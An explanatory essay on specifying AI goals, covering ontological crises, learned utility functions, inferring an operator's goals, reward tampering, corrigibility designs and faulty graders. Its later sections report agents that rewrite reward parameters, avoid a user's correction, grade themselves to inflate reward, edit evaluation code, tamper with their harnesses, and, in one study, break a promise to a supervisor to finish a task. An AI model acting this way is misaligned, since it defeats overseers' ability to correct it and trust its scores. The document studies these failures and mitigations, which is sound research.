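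*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) confirms that the picture planners described earlier rank plans purely by comparing latent states. But a latent state there is an encoding of a camera image, or a prediction of one, so these planners are still scoring observations and don't follow Hibbard's advice. Suppose the robot can hold a photograph of the finished scene in front of its camera, and its world model correctly predicts what the camera will then see. That plan would have a cost close to zero. To get Hibbard's protection, the latent state would have to still represent what is behind the photograph.

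### When the agent changes its model

A specification that matches the agent's model may stop matching it as the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discusses an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent knows classical physics, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If engineers then give it a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms in the classical sense, so the agent would make better predictions but be unable to score them. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* because the agent's ontology, the set of objects and variables its model uses to describe the world, no longer contains what its goal refers to.

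A utility function over observations avoids the crisis, since learning doesn't change what the agent's sensors can output. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

His solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and then apply the old utility function:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

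The translation φ gives, for each new state *s*, a probability for each old state *s′*. To find it, de Blanc also introduces a translation ψ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A program searches for the φ and ψ that minimise

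$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi\, T_0^x\, \varphi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\,\varphi\big)$$

plus the same terms with the roles of the two models exchanged. $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state after action *x*, and *A* holds the probabilities of each observation. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

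De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one, but then it discovers that there are five. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last row applies the same translation to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing in old cell 3.

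| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end of the new corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to new cell 4, which is next to the right-hand end, as old cell 3 was. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the four-cell corridor, so neither model can show which one the designer meant.

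De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that are guaranteed to survive translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is certain to be a function of Bob's, whichever explanation Bob uses, if hers meets two conditions:

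- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. You can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two well-separated portions. Once you know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about the other.

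Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give the guarantee. Bob's hidden variable could be a complete description of $X_1$, which accounts for anything that $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work out Alice's variable from $X_2$ alone. The theorem tolerates small violations of its conditions.

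The theorem helps with de Blanc's thermostat agent, because if the quantum model predicts the gas as well as the classical one did, it also represents the temperature somewhere. But the theorem doesn't show where, and many things people care about probably don't meet its conditions. For example, somebody's agreement to a medical procedure may have left a trace in only one place, such as one person's memory, and then the redundancy condition fails.

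### Writing the function or learning it

So far, somebody has always written the first utility function by hand. Millidge (2023), in *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, argues that nobody could write one by hand for most real-world goals, even a goal as crude as maximising the number of paperclips in the reachable universe. The paperclip function has to output the number of paperclips, and its input must be either the agent's observations or its internal estimate of the state of the world.

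If the utility function is computed from observations, the designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like. The agent would also get credit only for paperclips in view, so it would lose utility by looking away from them to make more. If it added a sensor or shut one down for maintenance, the function might stop working.

A utility function computed from the internal estimate still counts paperclips when the agent isn't looking at them. But a fixed function may break whenever the agent reorganises its representations, as in de Blanc's crisis. Even if those representations eventually stop changing, the designer has to write the function at the start, in terms of variables that a future superintelligence has yet to learn. Millidge concedes that he can't prove this is impossible, but he concludes that a capable planning agent will need a utility function learned from examples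 of situations and their utilities. Chess and Go are exceptions, because people know the rules and the winning condition in advance.

He sees some advantages in this. People could correct a learned function by giving it more data, and it should generalise about as well as the agent's other networks, since engineers would build it the same way. He also expects that a planner pushing the function far beyond its training data would act incoherently, which would limit the harm the agent could do.

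One reader objected to that last claim, arguing that choosing the best action under a broken utility function is still coherent, so the agent would probably pursue some bizarre goal competently. The reader offered AIXI as an existence proof, since in theory it can consistently maximise a function that depends only on its sensor inputs. The objection seems right, at least for functions whose values don't jump wildly. Another reader complained that Millidge uses reward, value and utility interchangeably, and a third pointed out that AIXI maximises a reward it receives and so has no utility function in Millidge's sense. Neither point affects the main argument.

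A more serious gap is that a designer could write part of the function and let the agent learn the rest. The designer would write the function in ordinary human concepts, and the agent would learn how its own variables correspond to them, much as Hibbard proposed. Millidge replies that if the agent learns the correspondence from examples, the result is a learned utility function with an extra step. That is partly true, but people could still read and correct the hand-written part. OPINE-World, which keeps its goal as a short program, shows how useful this can be, though only in small games.

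Learning a utility function doesn't prevent ontological crises either. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains a goal cost for a planner that works from images, while keeping the encoder and world model fixed. As with LeCun's intrinsic cost, retraining the encoder could break the goal cost, and engineers would probably have to train the cost again.

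Some researchers doubt that the goal should be a separate function computed from a finished model. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's way of dividing the world into states and its sense of what is desirable emerge together from its goal. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, suggests replacing utility functions with "goal-models", which represent how an agent wants the world to be, as a world model represents how the world is. Ngo calls his idea inchoate, and it isn't yet clear how an engineer would build a goal-model.

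### Reading a person's goals from the world model

A sufficiently good world model would have to predict people, and to predict people it would need some information about what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which three participants in a research programme wrote under the supervision of John Wentworth, proposes using that information as the agent's utility function. The agent resembles EfficientZero, with a larger world model and a stronger search. Its designers would proceed roughly as follows:

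1. Train the world model only to predict observations accurately.
2. Search the world model for the part that represents one particular person, the operator, and extract a probability distribution over the policies that the operator might be following.
3. Infer from those policies what the operator's utility function is likely to be. This function scores sequences of latent states.
4. Attach a planner that searches for actions leading to sequences with high scores.

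The third step needs a way to choose between the many utility functions that could explain the same behaviour. The proposal first defines how competent a policy π is at achieving a utility function *U*:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi') \ge \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\,\big].$$

In words, pick a random policy π′ and ask how likely it is to achieve at least as much expected utility as π. The less likely this is, the more competent π is. A policy that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has a competence of 10. The probability of each utility function is then

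$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)} \times 2^{-K(U)},$$

where *K(U)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. A utility function is therefore plausible if it is simple and the operator is good at achieving it. Since the agent is unsure which policy the operator follows, it averages over the candidates.

Suppose the operator, Anna, makes tea most mornings, and there are only three candidate explanations, with invented numbers:

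| Candidate | *K(U)* | Chance that a random policy does as well | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wants tea every morning | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 80% |
| She wants tea except on the days she didn't make it | 20 | 1/4,096 | 1/256 | 0.3% |
| She doesn't care about anything | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 20% |

The second candidate fits Anna's behaviour best, but its list of exceptions makes it too complicated, so the formula ranks it below the candidate in which Anna wants tea and sometimes forgets. The third candidate would be selected on simplicity alone, but every policy achieves it equally well, so Anna gets no credit for competence under it.

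One reader pointed out that simplicity alone cannot separate what an imperfect agent wants from how it acts, which is a known limit on inference from behaviour. The reply was that the preference for competent operators supplies the missing assumption. This helps only if the assumption is true of people, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* admits that it may not be. If people are bad at achieving what they would endorse on reflection, the formula may find a simple goal that they achieve well but would not endorse.

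The original post lists many other doubts. The second step requires listing all the computations inside a neural network, and it is unclear even in principle how to do that. The search for a competent agent might turn up a chess program, biological evolution or a thermostat-like device instead of the operator. Simplicity also depends on the language of description, so if the world model's variables are very different from human concepts, a strange goal may have a shorter description than a human one. The shortcuts that make the planner fast might develop goals of their own. By the end of the project, one of the three had come to see this last kind of problem as the main one, and another doubted that systems like EfficientZero would lead to general intelligence at all. They had tested the formula only on a very small example.

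Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that the most accurate model of a person may not be the one the person would want an AI to use. Someone who keeps failing to quit smoking may not want an AI to describe them as a competent smoker. He suggested using people's views about how an AI should model them to help choose the model, but he had no formal way to do it.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent with this design might act on its current guess when it should ask. To slightly simplify the commenter's numbers, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that people want to spend their lives in a blissful coma. Inducing the coma is worth +100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Inducing the coma then has an expected utility of 60 − 40 = 20. If the agent asks first and does as they wish, the expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so it should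 ask. But if it scores all futures with its current averaged utility function, in which a coma is always worth 20, asking is worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, and the agent induces the coma without asking. To avoid this, the utility function has to take into account what the agent would learn from the answer.

### What researchers can find in latent states

Hibbard's specifications and the search for an operator both depend on finding human concepts inside a learned model. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) explains that this is harder in models like V-JEPA 2 because they are designed without a component that turns latent states back into images. Researchers therefore train *probes*, small models that estimate a particular quantity from the latent state. In the usual procedure, described in *Delta-JEPA* (2026), researchers freeze the encoder, train a probe to predict a measured quantity such as an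 object's position, and check how close the predictions are to the measurements.

Training can sometimes make a quantity easier to read from the latent state. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) points out that training a model to predict its next latent state doesn't directly teach it to record the robot's physical state. Its system therefore also learns to relate single latent states to the robot's measured state, and pairs of latent states to changes in the robot's joint angles. This made physical quantities easier to identify and improved planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* reports that aligning latent states with measured physical states raised success rates on all four of its tasks, compared with training the model only to recover the robot's actions.

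Probes can also read predictions about the near future. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a navigation robot predicts a latent state 0.4 seconds ahead. Decoders recovered free space, the distance to surfaces and the layout of objects more accurately from that one latent state than from the summary features that four standard image encoders produced from the actual future image.

A probe that works doesn't guarantee a usable utility function. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that a representation can capture meaning well and still be hard to plan with. For example, two latent states may lie close together even though a robot cannot get from one to the other.

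These methods also need measurements to train on. An engineer can measure a joint angle or the distance to a wall thousands of times and train a probe on the results, but nobody has comparable measurements of what an operator wants. The robot world models may not contain that information anyway, because a model can predict how a block slides across a table without representing the aims of the person who wants it moved.

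## Whether an agent would tamper with its utility function

A utility module has to sit somewhere, perhaps as a file on a disk, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to reach it. There are three ways it could make its scores go up without doing its task:

- **Changing the function.** Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a certain sequence of moves, so a capable enough player could set the score directly.
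- **Changing the function's inputs.** The delusion box works this way. So would a self-driving car that used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.
- **Influencing the people who train the function.** If engineers keep retraining a reward model on human judgments, an agent can raise its future rewards by changing what those people approve of, or by keeping them from correcting a mistake.

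The Mario and GPS examples come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). The paper counts an agent's influence over people as a way of changing its utility function, because the effects of that influence end up in the function. This kind of influence deserves separate treatment because engineers can't prevent it by write-protecting a file. Exploiting a faulty grader without altering it is a different problem.

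### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. The reward at step *t* is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Two tiles of the grid represent the computer memory that holds the reward function. Each holds one of the function's parameters θ, which the agent flips between −1 and +1 by stepping on the tile. A third tile represents the user, who sets both parameters correctly (+1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks) when the agent steps there. The parameters start out reversed, so the function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds.

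The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table compares three plans by their reward per step once the objects are in place. It assumes that the goal area has room for all three objects.

| Plan | Reward the agent will receive | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the parameters alone and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond parameter and gather everything | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
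| Visit the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it will receive, so it flips the parameter. The remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to score every predicted future with the reward function the agent has now. At step *k*, the agent maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k),$$

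where $S_t$ is the state at step *t*. By the present function, a diamond in the goal area still costs 1, however much a future function would give for it. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from the switch.

How the agent treats the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it realises that its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then, it foresees that meeting the user would lead it to gather the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as if it would follow its present function forever, meeting the user makes no difference to its predicted score. The user stands on its direct route, so it walks through, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. The designers wanted this result, but the layout helped, because an agent that is indifferent to correction would not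 make a detour to get it.

Everitt and colleagues reach these conclusions with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to the reward it maximises. For the ordinary agent, the chain is action → parameter → reward. Scoring with the present function removes this chain but leaves a longer one:

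action → parameter → later action → later state → reward.

This gives the agent a reason to protect its function. If the agent also plans as if its later actions will follow its present function, that chain disappears too. An agent has no motive if there is no chain, but a chain only makes a motive possible.

The diagrams also leave out some arrows by assumption. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, though, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

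### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard's proof that an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function covers any agent that scores the future with its present function, in any environment that meets his premises. At each step, the agent chooses an action *a* and also the policy π′ that it will use next, which may be any program on a list that includes its present one. The value of a policy π after a history *h* is

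$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha), \qquad v(\pi', ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi', hao),$$

where *a* and π′ are what π chooses after *h*, and ρ gives the agent's probability for each observation *o*. The function *u* is always the present one, even when π′ would pursue something else. The agent's own policy, π\*, chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He then argues by contradiction:

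1. Suppose that π\* at some point takes an action and switches to a different policy, π′. Then π′ must be worth strictly more than π\* after that action.
2. The value after an action is an average over possible observations. So there must be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more.
3. At that point, both policies have the same history and therefore the same present utility. The advantage of π′ must come from the action and next policy that it goes on to choose.
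4. But π\* chooses the best pair available, and the pair that π′ would choose is available to it. So π′ has no advantage, and π\* never switches.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, it predicts that its altered self would have no reason to win its games, counts those games as losses and doesn't type the command.

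The proof doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports who won. Likewise, an agent whose utility function scores camera images would keep that function but still forge the images. Hibbard's model-based utility function removes the incentive to forge them, but according to the 2021 paper, this works only if the function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

### How much the premises matter

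Hibbard's argument depends heavily on his third premise, because without it an agent that saw no difference between keeping its policy and changing it might change it. The 2016 paper proves a stronger result. If an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its behaviour, every modification it makes under an optimal policy is harmless, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

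The other agents in that paper do worse. One scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then, so its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1. Another uses its present function but ignores how a modification would change its later actions, so it is indifferent to modifications. It may make a disastrous one, and it has no reason to protect its program from accidents. The agent that accepted the user's correction in the grid has essentially this design.

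The proofs also assume that the agent knows which actions would modify it and calculates expected utility exactly, although its beliefs about the world may be wrong. A Mars rover violates the first assumption if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, changing its own policy without choosing to. An agent that estimates values with a neural network will make errors, and if it compares thousands of possible programs, it may mistake a bad one for a strict improvement.

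Finally, the utility function must not be something the agent still has to learn. Hibbard's agent can keep improving its world model because it does so from its history, not by choosing a new policy. But Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns about people, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

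Retraining an agent's world model, even to improve it, can break a utility function that takes the agent's beliefs as input, much as in de Blanc's ontological crisis. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the retraining, unless somebody updated the utility function to match the new model.

### When the present function is wrong

An agent that protects its goal is only reassuring if the goal is right. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the goal was wrong, and the agent that took the most care to preserve it was the one that avoided the user. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. One way to make an agent corrigible is to have it plan as if its present utility function will last forever, but such an agent never prepares for a correction. It may spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend the next hour pushing them out.

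Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In the first, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Since the agent can't change the fact, it has no reason to distort the evidence. In the grid, if the agent trusts the user, it goes to the user first to find out what to gather. The weakness is that designers have to tell the agent how people's feedback relates to what those people want. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also value information so highly that it forces the user to answer questions.

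The second design uses the reward function that people *would have* installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the user gains it nothing, because the manipulation doesn't happen in the imagined history. This design addresses the problem of influencing people most directly, but it can make the agent ignore a real correction. If the user spots a mistake only because of something the agent actually did, the imagined history doesn't include the correction.

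Everitt and colleagues suggest making the learning procedure replaceable and the agent indifferent to its replacement. If either design caused trouble, people could switch the agent to following the last function they installed. These are design principles, and later work would have to turn them into practical, scalable algorithms.

### What deep-learning agents do

The planners that work towards a goal picture score every predicted state with their current goal, as the proofs require. But they don't model the file that stores the picture or how replacing it would change their behaviour. They would probably accept a new goal as readily as the agent that walked through the user's tile, and for a similar reason. MuZero doesn't meet the proofs' requirement, because its reward head learns to predict the rewards that actually arrive. If tampering brought extra reward during training, the head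 would learn to predict that reward, and the search would favour plans that produce more of it.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning usually have no present utility function to plan with, so the proofs don't apply to them. Whether they tamper depends on what their training has reinforced. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. Late in o3's training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9%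 if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reward seems to have become the model's target to a considerable degree here, though Turner was right that it need not.

Agents of this kind often set their own reward when they can. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained two small language models using the grades they gave themselves as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its accuracy was about 0.20. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), reinforcement-learning agents that could refill their own reward signal did so and left their task unsolved, although solving it would have been optimal. A modest penalty for refilling made them solve it.

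Tampering also occurs when agents have to find the scoring code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models realistic tasks with opportunities to cheat. The models cheated in 0% to 13.9% of cases, and altering the evaluation was among the main methods for four of them, including o3. Restricting file access, protecting the evaluation and making checks stricter cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly reducing performance. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such isolation to hold against agents of unlimited capability.

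The closest real counterpart to Hibbard's self-modifying agent is a system that rewrites its own *harness*, the code that runs a language model, measures its results and decides which version to keep. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model check the published records of five systems, four of which improve themselves in this way. It flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of rounds, depending on the system. The flags include tampering unrelated to scoring and don't establish intent. On planted examples, the checker found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless edits. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agents, 80 to 100 rounds later.

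Such a system can favour tampering even if no model in it is trying to cheat. It keeps the version with the best recorded score, so an edit that inflates a version's score makes the system more likely to keep that version. The remedy is to score each new version with the old evaluator, which resembles planning with the present function. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with small open models that were supposed to improve machine-learning programs. The agents tried to edit their evaluator in half of all runs, but this may only be because one of the two kinds of agent always did so and the other never did. When an untouched outside copy of the evaluator scored the runs, the edits did not affect the result, but the runs took about 25 to 31% longer.

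## Writing goals as code and learning them from people

An agent that protects its utility function from tampering also protects any mistakes in it. Mistakes occur both in functions learned from human judgments and in functions people write as code, where even a short, readable program can reward the wrong thing.

### A readable mistake

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, give the example of an instruction to write a title for a blog post and wrap it in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. An automatic grader might simply look for the brackets. In simplified Python:

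```
def reward(answer):
    return 1 if re.search("<<.+>>", answer) else 0
```

This code gives 1 to "<<Ten Ways to Cook Rice>>", but also to "<<title>>", which a language model can copy from the instruction. The code is easy to read, but a reader has to think of the bad answer to notice the problem.

Guo and colleagues add a second check, in which a language model judges whether the answer serves the instruction's purpose. An answer earns the reward only if it passes both checks. They measured the effect with trap instructions that invite shortcuts like this one, and kept the results out of the training reward. The share of traps on which the trained model took a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. The drawback is that part of the objective is now a neural network.

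### Rewards and rules for a steel mill

Hand-written rewards for physical tasks usually add up several terms. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated mill that rolls a hot steel slab thinner over as many as 25 passes. The reward subtracts 5 points per pass and has four other terms: progress towards the right grain size in the metal, use of the mill's capacity, accuracy of the final grain size, and accuracy of the final temperature. A pass that exceeds the mill's force or torque limits loses points.

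A language model wrote programs to control the mill and revised them to raise this reward. On 81 test jobs, the best program scored 31% more than a simple hand-written controller, but it exceeded the limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the simple one. When a limit is enforced only by a penalty, a controller can score higher by breaking it if the gain exceeds the penalty. If the designers meant the limits to be absolute, they needed to forbid passes that exceeded them.

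Logical specifications can express absolute rules. Siboni and colleagues wrote 11 such specifications and checked 174 programs with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Z3 proved that all 174 obey three safety rules, including never rolling the slab thinner than the target.

The best program nevertheless got stuck on 5 of 42 unusual jobs. In one, it had rolled a slab to 5.400015 mm and needed to reach 2 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the mill's limit of 3.4 mm per pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The mill ignored passes below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the request until the job ended. This broke no safety rule, because leaving the slab unchanged could not make it too thin. A rule requiring progress would have caught the fault, but nobody had thought to include one.

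The checking software had faults too. An early version "proved" another rule for 63 programs because it wrongly treated the thickness removed per pass as a constant.

Language models can also write the reward function itself. Eureka, a 2024 system for simulated robots, has a language model write several reward programs, trains a robot with each, and uses the results to prompt the model for better ones. This saves labour and produces readable code, but people still need to supply the measure of success that Eureka uses to compare the robots. If that measure is wrong, Eureka will favour reward programs that are wrong in the same way.

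### Learning from comparisons

The usual way to train a reward model on human comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Suppose a person watches two short clips of a robot. The reward model $\hat r$ scores every step, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the totals for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

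$$P = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_0-R_1)}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \log P + (1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 if they had no preference.

Suppose the robot carries a box in the first clip and throws it in the second. An untrained reward model gives the carry a total of 1 and the throw 2, so it predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 0.27, that the person prefers the carry. The person prefers the carry, so the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training raises the carry's total and lowers the throw's. When the totals reach 2.5 and 1, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

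Only the difference between the totals matters. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a total of 2.5 doesn't by itself mean that a clip is good.

The comparison also doesn't record why the person chose the carry. If every careful clip in the data is also slow, a function that rewards slowness fits the judgments as well as one that rewards care. The model allows for human error, but it assumes that errors are random and more common when two results are close in value. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Researchers have found biases of this kind in trained reward models.

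### Adding reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues collect some of the missing information by asking people for reasons. Their system, DROPJ, first learns a world model from recordings without rewards. A person then plays for a few minutes inside the world model, where crashes are harmless. The system cuts this play into short clips and shows them in pairs, and the person says which clip they prefer and whether each one is safe. A planner then chooses actions using the world model and a reward model learned from these answers.

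The reasons change the label μ. For example, μ might be 1 if the person rejected the second clip because it was unsafe, and 0.75 if they just liked the first one better. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when *P* is 0.75, which happens when the totals differ by log 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The reward model therefore learns to separate safe from unsafe behaviour by a wider margin than good from mediocre behaviour.

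The test was a car-racing game in which drivers should avoid grass, potholes and other cars. Safety reasons from real users could make the agent's driving significantly safer, but they sometimes worsened its performance or another kind of safety. Some ambiguity remains because designers choose the list of reasons and how much each one counts, and the reward model still has to learn which features of a clip made it unsafe.

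### Learning from demonstrations

A set of good answers also contains information about what people want. In July 2026, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduced PARED, which turns such demonstrations into a reward that people can read. It describes each answer by eight numbers. One is for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for length, and the rest describe the answer's topics. A simple classifier then estimates the probability *D* that an answer came from the demonstrator and not from the model in training:

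$$D = \sigma\big(w \cdot P_2(z) + b\big), \qquad r = \log D.$$

Here *z* holds the eight features, and $P_2(z)$ contains these features, their squares and the product of each pair. σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A person can look at each of the 44 weights in *w* to see how a feature, or a pair of features, affects the reward.

Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. The demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and had a third language model compare the trained versions' answers with the original's. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

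| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Imitate, then maximise the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Imitate, then PARED | 85.8% |

The demonstrations evidently contained something useful that the model had not learned by imitation alone. PARED's advantage over maximising the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness did not hold for a second model, Gemma 3 4B. On that model, imitation followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, compared with 75.9% for imitation followed by maximising the average.

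Readable weights proved useful when PARED went wrong. In one version, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and never updated it. Its weights for length were positive for both audiences, and during training the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the trained model's answers as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrator's own about 92% of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1%.

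The standard version of PARED avoids this by repeatedly refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers, which kept the answers near 648 tokens long. However, the reward then depends on which model is being trained. If a model matched the demonstrator perfectly on the eight features, no classifier could use them to tell the two apart, and every answer would earn the same reward. The final function therefore mostly describes what the current model still gets wrong, and it might be a poor goal for a different agent. It is also only partly readable, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another language model.

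### Training against a faulty grader

Developers now train language models on many tasks with automatic graders. A grader may be a suite of tests for a program, or a language model that checks an answer against a list of criteria. These graders make mistakes, and studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much that matters.

The most optimistic paper is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of graders. They then scored the trained models with three leading language models, which they also used as the standard for judging the graders. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, was a strong grader. On average, models trained with it scored 1 point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best grader for each setting, and grading cost 98.8% less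 than with the reference models.

A grader's agreement with the reference models didn't reliably predict how well training would go. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and training with it as the grader went well. Another small model, Qwen3 8B, had about the same agreement score, but models trained with it ended up worse than before training. Very weak graders could also do harm. Plesner and colleagues did not study which errors caused which outcomes, and they acknowledge that the reference models may share biases. If a trained model had learned a trick that fools both its grader and the reference models, the final scores would not show it.

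In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same programming tasks. The original set has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. The replacement has about 105 per task. Zhang trained identical copies of a small model on 250 tasks, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the replacement, and specified the main analysis in advance. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the models trained with the replacement tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

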